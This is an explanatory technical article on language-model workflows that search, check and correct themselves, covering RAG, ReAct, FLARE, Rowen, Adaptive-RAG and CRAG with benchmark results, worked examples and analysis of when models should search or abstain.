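# Language-model workflows that search, reason, check and correct themselves

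## How a language model with a search tool can check and correct itself

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. With a search tool, it can also use documents that were not in its training data. Many question-answering systems now alternate between searching, drafting an answer and checking the work. Each pass through these three steps is a round. A controller, which may be ordinary code or a model, decides whether to search again, discard a source, rewrite the draft or stop.

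### What training leaves behind

*A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection and absorbs that collection's facts, errors and outdated statements up to a cutoff date. Fine-tuning then trains it to follow instructions. The result is a set of numerical weights that make some continuations likelier than others, not a database with a record for every fact and an empty field where one is missing. Even if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, some date is still a likely continuation.

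In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such confident inventions hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace them to two causes.

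One is statistical. Any model that generates statements can also serve as a classifier of statements: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. For a model whose probabilities match its training data reasonably well, they prove that, roughly,

$$\text{error rate when generating} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when classifying}.$$

Unlike spelling, birthdays have no pattern that a classifier can learn, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates and only one right one. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because the text mentions them often.

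The other cause is grading, which explains why fine-tuning has not fixed the problem. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but its error rate was above three quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

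### Plain RAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages from an outside collection and giving them to the model before it answers. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, because a whole document is too coarse to match against a question, and builds an index of them. A sparse index records which words occur in which passages. A dense index stores an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

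The retriever scores passages against the question and returns a ranked list. A slower model, the reranker, may then reorder the top of that list. The best passages go into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the options at every stage. Sparse search is good at finding rare names and codes but misses paraphrases, which dense search catches, so many systems run both and merge the rankings.

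The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their retriever compared the embedding $q(x)$ of a question $x$ with the embedding $d(z)$ of each passage $z$, and one version of the system weighted the possible answers $y$ accordingly:

$$p(z|x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right), \qquad p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z).$$

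The RAG system weights each passage by how closely it resembles the question, not by whether it contains the answer. It still worked well. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 44.5% of its answers exactly matched a reference answer. T5, which answered from training alone with no search, reached 34.5%, although it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG system's generator had only 400 million. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the RAG system was still right 11.8% of the time, so a correct answer from such a system doesn't prove that the search worked.

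### One search on a two-step question

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from several documents. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of this example: Which novel by the author of *Armada* was Steven Spielberg going to film? The Wikipedia article on *Armada* gives the author, Ernest Cline, and the article on Cline leads to *Ready Player One*.

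Plain RAG searches once, using the question's own words. Those words can lead to the article on *Armada*, but they don't include Cline's name. The search therefore has little to match in the second article, and pages about Spielberg's other films may well outrank it. The model gets one useful passage and some irrelevant ones, and answers anyway, perhaps with *Armada* or with a different book, one that Spielberg filmed. No part of the system compares the passages with what the question requires, and the wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one would.

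Qi and colleagues measured the gap on an index of 5.2 million Wikipedia introductions. They compared ten results from the original question with five results from each of two queries, one aimed at each document. The paired queries improved retrieval of the first document by 6.68% and of the second by 49.09%. (They derived those queries with the right documents in hand, so this is closer to a ceiling than to what a working system would get.)

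Their search engine matched words, but embeddings haven't fully fixed the problem. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) compares retrieval methods on three multi-hop datasets and finds embedding search insufficient by itself. In *Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (2026), limiting a multi-round retriever to its first round reduced its chances of finding all the supporting passages more than any other change tested.

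A good current model would probably answer the *Armada* question correctly from memory, since the film came out in 2018. Questions about a company's internal files can require the same two steps, and the model can't answer those from memory.

### The same question in a loop

Now add some parts. (What follows is an illustration. The system that Qi and colleagues built did write its second query from the first results, but it had no grader and no checker.)

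The first search runs as before and returns the *Armada* article and some film pages. This time, a retrieval evaluator, a component that scores whether passages are relevant to the question or sufficient to answer it, compares them with the question. The passages name the author, Ernest Cline, but contain nothing about his other novels, so they score low on sufficiency. That low score is a trigger, a signal that starts a search or a correction. The controller then takes a corrective action by keeping the *Armada* article, dropping the film pages and starting another search. The model writes a new query, "Ernest Cline", from a prompt containing the question and the kept article.

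The second search returns the article on Cline, and the evaluator accepts it. The model drafts "*Ready Player One*". An answer checker then scores whether the draft is supported, complete and correct, in this case by looking for text that links the novel to both Cline and a Spielberg film. If the draft were "*Armada*", the link to a Spielberg film would be missing, and the controller could send the draft back for rewriting. If the collection had no article on Cline, further searches would fail too, and the model should abstain. The loop needs a stopping rule, even if it is only a cap on the number of rounds.

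Every added part can also be wrong. An evaluator might wrongly approve a page about the Spanish Armada. If the article on Cline contains a mistake, a checker that compares the draft with the article will let the mistake through.

The term "self-regulation" comes from the psychology of metacognition, the study of how people keep track of their own thinking and steer it. It means monitoring one's own work and acting on the results, as a student does when they reread a page they couldn't summarise. In the loop, the evaluator and the checker monitor the work, and the controller acts on their results. A system that scores its drafts but returns them regardless of the score is not self-regulating. Self-regulation does not imply inner awareness, since even a short script with a numerical threshold qualifies.

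A language model can check its own answers without a search tool. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers with this check, but also fewer correct ones, because the system sometimes abstained when the model had answered correctly.

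### Who decides the next step

Tang and colleagues propose sorting these systems by "who decides the control flow", which is a better test than whether they loop. The designer of a fixed pipeline sets the steps and their order in advance, including any loops, whereas in agentic RAG the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

Whether a system is agentic or a pipeline depends on whether the model chooses the next step, not on the number of rounds. In the system of Qi and colleagues, a model wrote every query, but the designers fixed the number of searches, so it is a pipeline. The *Armada* loop is also a pipeline if its controller is a rule such as "search again when sufficiency is below 0.5, at most three times". It becomes agentic when the model reads the passages and chooses whether to search, answer or give up.

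Either the designer or the model can decide what a corrective workflow does next. CRAG scores the retrieved passages and follows set rules for what to do with each score, while Self-RAG trains the model to decide when to retrieve and to grade what comes back. Some workflows are harder to classify. If a language model grades the passages and code turns the grade into an action, the designer strictly still decides, because the designer chose the action for each grade. But if one possible grade amounts to "search again", there is little difference between grading the passages and deciding what to do next.

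The distinction between fixed pipelines and agentic systems is still useful in practice. Any loop needs a rule for deciding whether to run another round, and Tang and colleagues point out that this rule can end the work a round too early. An engineer can read the rule in a fixed pipeline and work out the worst case, but in an agentic system the policy, which maps the current state to the next action, is at least partly in the model's weights, so the engineer has to run the system to find out what the policy does.

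### ReAct

The agentic side of these workflows takes much of its form from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which interleaved a model's reasoning with its use of tools. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, wrote a thought, then an action, then received an observation, and repeated this cycle until it finished. When answering questions, it had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page by name, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. Formally, *ReAct* enlarged the set of available actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought is an action in $\mathcal{L}$ that changes nothing outside the model but is added to the context that shapes the next step. In the main experiments, the model had no special training, only a prompt with a handful of worked examples.

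ReAct's scores were modest for a method that later became so influential. On the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA, it gave the exact reference answer 27.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% for searching without written thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without search. On the claim-verification dataset Fever, ReAct beat reasoning alone by 60.9% to 56.3%.

The kind of failure changed more. Yao and colleagues read samples of HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without search, and for none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% came from faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same steps, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Their best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from a hybrid in which the designers added a rule to ReAct's loop. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the system fell back on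 a majority vote among chains of reasoning written without search.

There is some doubt about why ReAct worked at all. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its gains on AlfWorld, a text game, to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and gives the interleaving no credit. That finding concerns planning in a game, so it doesn't transfer automatically to answering questions. The pattern outlived the prompt in any case. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), surveying agentic reasoning, write the policy of such systems as a thought $z_t$ followed by an action $a_t$, given the history $h_t$:

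$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t) \cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

### The questions and the measures

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of about 113,000 questions that is often used in this field. Crowd workers read pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote questions that required both, and marked the sentences they relied on. For example, one question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. One paragraph identifies the member as Andrew Wood, and the other names his earlier band, Malfunkshun.

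Many of these multi-step questions turned out to have shortcuts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, cite a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied text was best known for a satirical novel, so a model could skip identifying Kurt Vonnegut as the author. To prevent such shortcuts, they built MuSiQue, a set of about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, by combining single-step questions. They tested each combination by hiding the earlier answer that a later step depends on, and dropped it if a strong model could still solve that step. To answer "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", a model must find that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and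 the steps are independent, it gets all $k$ steps right with probability $p^k$, which is about 66% for four steps at $p = 0.9$.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which instead tests models on 14,000 questions, many of them about little-known subjects. Each question is built from a template and asks for a single fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Without retrieval, the largest GPT-Neo model correctly answered 16% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, and a much stronger GPT-3 model answered only 19%. Both models are long obsolete. Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects and sometimes hurt on famous ones, where a misleading passage could lead a model to get wrong what it would otherwise have recalled correctly.

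The usual measures are these:

- Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.
- F1 gives partial credit for shared words, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. "Cline's Ready Player One" against "Ready Player One" gets 0.86, and an exact match of zero.
- Recall is the share of the gold evidence, the passages that a benchmark's makers marked as needed to reach the answer, that the retriever returns. Finding only the *Armada* article scores 50%.
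- NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) rewards a retriever for ranking relevant passages high. Each one earns credit divided by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, and the total is then divided by that of a perfect ranking. A lone relevant passage in third place scores 0.5.
- Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, whether or not the claims are true.

All three datasets draw on public material older than the models now being tested, so part of any score may come from memory. Tang and colleagues recommend comparing the same model's results closed-book, with retrieved passages, and with gold evidence. A model given the gold evidence may still answer from memory, so a stricter test is to remove the evidence, or replace it with passages that contradict it, and see whether the answer changes.

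## Deciding when to search and what to ask

At each step, the controller has the user's question, any passages from earlier searches and whatever the model has written so far. It must choose between searching and answering, and a search needs a query. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, express both choices as one function of the user's input $x$ and the text so far $y_{<t}$:

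$$q_t = \text{qry}(x, y_{<t}).$$

If the query $q_t$ comes out empty, the model carries on writing without a search.

Researchers use "over-search" for searching when the system did not need to, and "under-search" for answering without a search that was needed. Over-search wastes time and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, had the open model Qwen3-32B answer about 2,000 trivia questions from memory and then again with five Wikipedia passages each. With the passages, 9.2% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.6%.

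Those two rates limit what any trigger can achieve. If searching corrects a share $\rho^+$ of answers and spoils a share $\rho^-$, a perfect trigger would search only in the cases that make up $\rho^+$. Its lead over the better of two crude policies, always searching and never searching, is exactly

$$\min(\rho^+, \rho^-).$$

For Qwen3-32B that is 9.2 points. A trigger helps most when the retriever is mediocre. Dong and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on questions that each came with a small pool of passages, usually containing the answer. In that test, five passages spoiled only 2% to 4% of answers, so even a perfect trigger could hardly beat searching every time.

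### Asking the model

The simplest way to decide whether to search is to ask the model if it already knows enough to answer. *MetaRAG* (2026) prompts the model with the user's question, the number of steps taken and the history of queries and results, and instructs it to output "Yes" if it has enough knowledge to answer confidently. This needs no training and works with any model, but it requires an extra pass through the model. Tang and colleagues point out that this pass can use more resources than the keyword lookup it is meant to save.

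The bigger problem is that the "Yes" comes from the same weights as the answer. If those weights make a wrong birthday look likely, they may well make "Yes" look likely too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October 2026 figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. A system that searched only when the model would otherwise decline to answer would skip the search on the questions the model guessed on, even though it needed help with them.

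That is only a rough guide, since a model that guesses when it has to answer might still search when it can. A low guessing rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would score 0% and would search for everything, even facts it already knows.

### Agreement between answers

Rowen, a system by Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, doesn't ask the model about its confidence. It checks whether the model's answers change when the question's wording or language does. The model first reasons its way to an answer and writes six rewordings of the question. It answers each rewording in English, translates it into Chinese and answers it again. The same model then judges whether the two answers agree, and the score is the share of pairs that do:

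$$Z_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} C(P^j, P^j_{\mathcal{T}}), \qquad k = 6,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the English question-and-answer pair $P^j$ matches its Chinese counterpart $P^j_{\mathcal{T}}$ and 0 if it doesn't. Below a threshold, Rowen searches the web and has the model repair its original answer. Otherwise the original answer stands.

Chinese is included because a model can repeat the same mistake however a question is reworded in English, but its knowledge often differs between languages. Another version compares the model's answers with those of a second model, and the hybrid adds the scores from both comparisons.

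With GPT-3.5, the hybrid raised the share of truthful answers on the TruthfulQA dataset from 47.9% to 59.3% while searching on only 23% of questions. The best rival method reached 55.1%. (The paper's text puts the lead over the strongest rival at 16.74%, which its own results don't support.)

Published counts of the model calls differ. Ding and colleagues count eight per TruthfulQA question. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, ran the hybrid on six other question sets and counted between 53 and 80. Answering six rewordings in two languages and with a second model already produces 18 answers, so Ding and colleagues presumably count parallel calls as one.

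### Low-probability words

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) it writes. Jiang and colleagues' method, FLARE, works one sentence at a time and uses those probabilities to decide when to search. In their example, a model writes about Joe Biden's education. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

1. **Draft.** Without looking at any passages, the model writes a temporary next sentence: "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania."
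2. **Check.** The tokens of "Joe Biden attended" all have probabilities above 0.9, but those of "the University of Pennsylvania" are around 0.3. A single token below the threshold $\theta$ is enough to trigger a search.
3. **Form the query.** FLARE can delete the doubtful tokens, which leaves "Joe Biden attended". Alternatively, it has a model write a question whose answer would be the doubtful phrase: "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"
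4. **Retrieve.** The search returns a passage that names the University of Delaware.
5. **Redraft.** With the passage in its prompt, the model writes the sentence again: "Joe Biden attended the University of Delaware." It then drafts the next sentence.

If $\hat{s}_t$ is the temporary sentence and $D_{q_t}$ the passages that the query returns, the text that FLARE keeps is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \geq \theta, \\ \text{LM}([D_{q_t}, x, y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

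Deleting the low-probability words matters because a search for the whole sentence could return pages about the University of Pennsylvania. On the 2WikiMultihopQA dataset, exact match rose from 48.8% with whole sentences to 51.0% with those words removed. On two other datasets, searching with the generated questions worked about as well as deleting the words.

FLARE scored 51.0%, compared with 39.4% for a single search at the start and 28.2% for no search. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, the single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE reached 77.3%. Its StrategyQA score fell once more than half of the sentences triggered a search. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain on two further datasets, one of short dialogue turns and one of open-ended explanations. All these tests used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model,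 so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

FLARE's trigger has a weakness because a token's probability reflects the choice of words as well as the fact. A true sentence with five natural phrasings may contain several unlikely tokens and set off a pointless search. The model can also assign high probability to every token of a widespread misconception, so that no search happens. DRAGIN, a later method, solves part of this problem by ignoring common function words. FLARE also needs access to token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models whose providers don't expose them.

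### Sorting questions by difficulty

Before the model writes anything, a system can also decide how much to search. In *Adaptive-RAG*, by Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), a small language model reads the question and chooses whether to answer from memory, search once, or search repeatedly. "Paris is the capital of what?" should get no search. A question about when Malakoff's captors reached the area around Philipsburg takes four steps of reasoning and should get several searches.

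No dataset had such labels, so Jeong and colleagues made their own. They ran all three regimes on a sample of questions and labelled each question with the simplest regime that produced a correct answer. If all three failed, they labelled the question according to its source dataset, using "search once" for single-step datasets and "search repeatedly" for multi-hop ones.

Tang and colleagues quote the regimes' times as 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds per query, with 9%, 53% and 38% of queries going to each. The original paper has the same times and gives the shares as 8.60%, 53.33% and 38.07%, so the average query takes

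$$0.0860 \times 0.35 + 0.5333 \times 3.08 + 0.3807 \times 27.18 \approx 12.0 \text{ seconds}.$$

Sending every query to the slowest regime would take an average of 27.18 seconds per query, so sorting the queries cuts the average time by about 56%. The slowest regime accounts for 86% of the remaining time. Searching exactly once for every query would take an average of 3.08 seconds, about a quarter of the average with sorting.

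The saving slightly reduces accuracy. With FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, the average F1 over six datasets was 44.3 for one search, 46.9 for Adaptive-RAG and 48.9 for repeated searching. Tang and colleagues also write that forcing repeated searches on single-step questions takes nine times as long and lowers F1 by 3.7 points. In the original results, that loss appears only on SQuAD. Repeated searching gained half a point on Natural Questions and made no difference on TriviaQA.

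The classifier picked the right label only 54.5% of the time. It did worst on questions the model could answer from memory, recognising about 31% of them and sending most of the rest to a search. That isn't surprising, because the classifier is given only the question, and the wording can suggest how many steps an answer needs but is a much weaker guide to what a particular model can answer from memory. With perfect labels, F1 would have been 56.3, at about twice the time of a single search.

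### Comparing the triggers

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. Of these methods, 27 were standard uncertainty measures not designed for retrieval. Mean entropy, for example, is the average spread of the model's probabilities at each token when it answers without searching. A small classifier trained on labelled questions then uses that average to decide whether to search.

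Self-knowledge in the table is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method assigns more doubt to a question the model got wrong from memory than to one it got right. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Ranges cover the six datasets.

| Method | Model calls per question | Searches per question | Self-knowledge (AUC) | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Accuracy, 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
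| Never search | 1 | 0 | – | 63.6% | 31.8% |
| Always search once | 1 | 1 | – | 61.0% | 37.4% |
| Mean entropy | 1.3–2.0 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.62–0.74 | 65.0% | 37.8% |
| FLARE | 2.1–5.1 | 1.4–4.1 | 0.51–0.62 | 64.8% | 42.4% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 1.5–5.2 | 0.5–3.6 | 0.49–0.71 | 62.8% | 45.4% |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 53–80 | 6.9–9.5 | 0.41–0.49 | 65.6% | 44.4% |

On TriviaQA, which mostly asks for single facts, mean entropy did about as well as Rowen with a tiny fraction of the computation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the simple measures comparable on multi-hop questions too, but that seems to overstate their performance on 2WikiMultihopQA, where Adaptive-RAG leads by more than seven points. On that dataset, the two methods were similarly good at identifying what the model knew, with AUCs of 0.71 for Adaptive-RAG and 0.68 for mean entropy. The larger difference is probably that mean entropy searched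 at most once, while Adaptive-RAG could search repeatedly.

Rowen's self-knowledge score, at or slightly below chance, may understate the method because its language check depends on the model answering well in Chinese. Ding and colleagues had left Llama models out of that role because their Chinese was weak.

A trigger can choose well when to search and still not save time. Dong and colleagues compared a confidence trigger with policies that ignore the question, such as searching for a random half of the queries. With an average budget of half a passage per query, the trigger beat these policies in all seven main settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. But the model must write a closed-book answer before its confidence can be measured. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this took 107 milliseconds, while retrieving one Wikipedia passage and answering with it took 132. A trigger that chooses between no passage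 and one therefore saves time over always searching only if it skips more than $107/132 \approx 81\%$ of searches.

When Dong and colleagues counted that time, the trigger kept its advantage in three of the four Wikipedia settings but lost in all three settings with ready-made pools. Confidence helped in deciding whether to search but was nearly useless for choosing between one passage and five.

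### Writing the query

A user's question is often a poor search query. Suppose the system has decided to search for an answer to the earlier question, "Which novel by the author of *Armada* was Steven Spielberg going to film?" The table shows what four methods might send to the retriever.

| Method | Possible query |
|---|---|
| Keyword rewriting | Armada novel author Spielberg film adaptation |
| Hypothetical answer (HyDE) | "Steven Spielberg will direct a film of *Starfall*, a novel by James Holloway, the author of *Armada*." |
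| Decomposition | "Who wrote *Armada*?", followed by "Which novel by Ernest Cline was Spielberg going to film?" |
| Reasoning step (IRCoT) | "*Armada* is a novel by Ernest Cline." |

Keyword rewriting rewords the question to look more like the documents without changing its meaning. Designers can prompt a model to do this, or train a small rewriter and leave the retriever and the answering model unchanged. According to Tang and colleagues, it helps most when questions and documents differ most in their wording. It can't supply Ernest Cline's name, though, because the workflow hasn't found it yet.

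HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, starts from the idea that an answer resembles a document more than a question does. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, have a language model write a passage that answers the question, true or not. An encoder turns the passage into an embedding, and the retriever looks for real documents with similar embeddings. The method can also use several invented passages $\hat{d}_1, \dots, \hat{d}_N$ and average their embeddings, as *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) describes it:

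$$\hat{v}_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\hat{d}_i).$$

The novel *Starfall* and its author, Holloway, in the table are made up, as they would be if a model didn't know the answer. Gao and colleagues rely on the encoder to filter out such details. Ideally the embedding keeps "novelist, science fiction, Spielberg film" and loses the name Holloway. A retriever that matches words would search for Holloway too. FLARE's Wikipedia searches matched words, which may be why deleting doubtful words helped. Tang and colleagues note more generally that a retriever will match invented text whether or not the collection supports it.

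Decomposition splits a multi-hop question into simpler ones. For example, "Why did the founder of Versus die?" becomes a question about who founded Versus and another about why that person died. The model can't fully write the second question until it has answered the first, so it has to produce the sub-questions as it goes. Decomposition was the strongest of the methods that Jiang and colleagues compared with FLARE, with an exact match of 47.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA. It depended on worked examples that people had split by hand for that type of question.

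*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) introduced IRCoT, which handles multi-hop questions without a separate step for writing queries. The system searches with the question, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning. The system uses that sentence as the next query, adds the results to the earlier passages, and repeats the cycle until the reasoning reaches an answer. In the *Armada* case, the sentence that names Ernest Cline leads to the article on him. IRCoT has hardly any trigger for searching, because it searches after every step that hasn't produced an answer.

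The evidence on IRCoT conflicts. When Jiang and colleagues searched with the previous sentence, as IRCoT does, exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA was 39.0%, no better than the 39.4% from a single search. They suspected that the previous sentence often concerns a different person or relation from the next one. Searching with a draft of the next sentence instead gave 48.8%. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured 45.4% for IRCoT on the same dataset, against 37.4% for a single search, and on HotpotQA IRCoT beat every other method they tried. One likely reason for the conflict is that Jiang and colleagues used their own simplified version, which discarded the old passages at each new search, while IRCoT keeps them. The model may need both passages to answer a question that combines two facts.

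### Needless and missing searches

When a model decides for itself whether to search, it often searches unnecessarily and often fails to search when it should. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two 7-billion-parameter models trained to search through reinforcement learning, on four multi-hop datasets. For each step where a model had searched, they asked it to answer the step's sub-question using only its memory and the preceding text. R1-Searcher didn't need 20.2% of its searches, and Search-R1 didn't need 27.7%. Among the steps where the models had not searched, 63% of R1-Searcher's and 34% of Search-R1's contained errors.

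Those last two figures probably overstate under-search, since a model can also go wrong by misreading a passage it already has. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define under-search differently. *HiPRAG* (2025), like Wu and colleagues, counts any incorrect step without a search as under-search, while the judge in *MetaRAG* leaves out cases where the evidence already supported the right answer but the model reasoned badly.

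Over-search is also hard to measure. The usual test, which *HiPRAG* also applies, is to remove the search and see whether the model still reaches the same answer. But *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) notes that a correct answer without a search may be a lucky guess, in which case the search was needed. It attributes under-search to models overestimating their own reliability, and over-search to models underestimating it. *SAAS* (2026) adds that rewarding only the final answer during training gives systems little incentive to limit their searches.

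Giving a model a search tool can make it more likely to answer unanswerable questions. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions were unanswerable because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise or left out essential information. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly withheld an answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

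Much of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained slightly. Searching was more consistently wasteful than harmful. When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept rising.

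## Grading what was found and choosing a correction

A retriever that ranks passages by similarity always returns its top few, even when none of them contains the answer. A corrective workflow therefore has an evaluator grade the passages before the model drafts an answer.

The best-known example is CRAG (corrective RAG), which Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. CRAG is a fixed pipeline that runs once per question. It works with any retriever and any answering model because it changes only the text that passes between them.

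### Scoring each passage

CRAG's evaluator is a fine-tuned version of T5-large, a language model with 0.77 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of the Llama-2 model that generates the answers. The retriever usually returns ten passages, and the evaluator scores each one separately against the question, from −1 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant).

Yan and colleagues used PopQA to train the evaluator, because the dataset records the Wikipedia article that each question is about. They labelled passages from that article 1, for relevant, even if the passages left out the answer. They labelled other search results, picked at random, −1. The evaluator therefore learned to recognise text from the right article.

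### From scores to an action

Two thresholds turn the ten scores into one of three actions. CRAG treats the search as Correct if at least one passage scores above the upper threshold $\tau^+$, and as Incorrect if every passage scores below the lower threshold $\tau^-$. Everything else is Ambiguous. Both conditions depend only on the highest score, so for scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ the rule is

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{Correct} & \text{if } \max_i s_i > \tau^+, \\ \text{Incorrect} & \text{if } \max_i s_i < \tau^-, \\ \text{Ambiguous} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

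On PopQA, the thresholds are 0.59 and −0.99. The table applies them to three invented sets of scores, with four passages each to keep it short.

| Scores | Highest | Action | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83, −0.41, −0.97, −1.00 | 0.83 | Correct | Filtered passages |
| 0.22, −0.35, −0.88, −0.99 | 0.22 | Ambiguous | Filtered passages and web results |
| −0.992, −0.995, −0.998, −0.999 | −0.992 | Incorrect | Web results only |

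If the best passage in the last row had scored −0.98, the action would have been Ambiguous. On PopQA, CRAG discards its passages only when the evaluator rates every one as almost certainly useless. Yan and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment and used different ones elsewhere, such as 0.95 and −0.91 for writing biographies. Anyone who applies CRAG to a new collection would probably have to choose new thresholds.

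"Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation" added the Ambiguous action because early versions with only two actions, Correct and Incorrect, depended too heavily on the evaluator being right. When the evaluator's score is unclear, the model gets both the refined text from the retrieved documents and the text from a web search.

### Filtering passages and searching the web

Most of the text in even a relevant passage doesn't help answer the question. When the grade is Correct or Ambiguous, CRAG cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, drops those below −0.5 and keeps at most the five highest-scoring. It then joins the remaining strips in their original order. For the PopQA question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", CRAG should keep the strip that describes him as a politician and drop a strip about another family member.

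When the grade is Incorrect or Ambiguous, CRAG searches the web. ChatGPT reduces the question to at most three keywords or phrases, here "Henry Feilden, occupation", and Google returns five links, with preference for Wikipedia pages. CRAG downloads the pages and uses the evaluator again to select paragraphs from them.

The model then answers. CRAG has no action for abstaining, and it doesn't apply the three-way rule again to check whether the web results are better than the passages they replaced.

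### What each part contributes

Yan and colleagues tested CRAG on 1,399 PopQA questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. They also tested versions with one part removed and versions that took the same action on every question. These are the results with Llama-2 7B as the answering model.

| System | Accuracy | Difference from CRAG |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 54.9% | – |
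| Plain RAG | 50.5% | −4.4 |
| Plain RAG with web search | 52.2% | −2.7 |
| CRAG without Correct | 53.2% | −1.7 |
| CRAG without Ambiguous | 54.0% | −0.9 |
| CRAG without Incorrect | 54.4% | −0.5 |
| Always Ambiguous | 52.7% | −2.2 |
| Always Correct | 52.4% | −2.5 |
| Always Incorrect | 47.0% | −7.9 |
| CRAG without keyword rewriting | 51.7% | −3.2 |
| CRAG without selecting web text | 50.9% | −4.0 |
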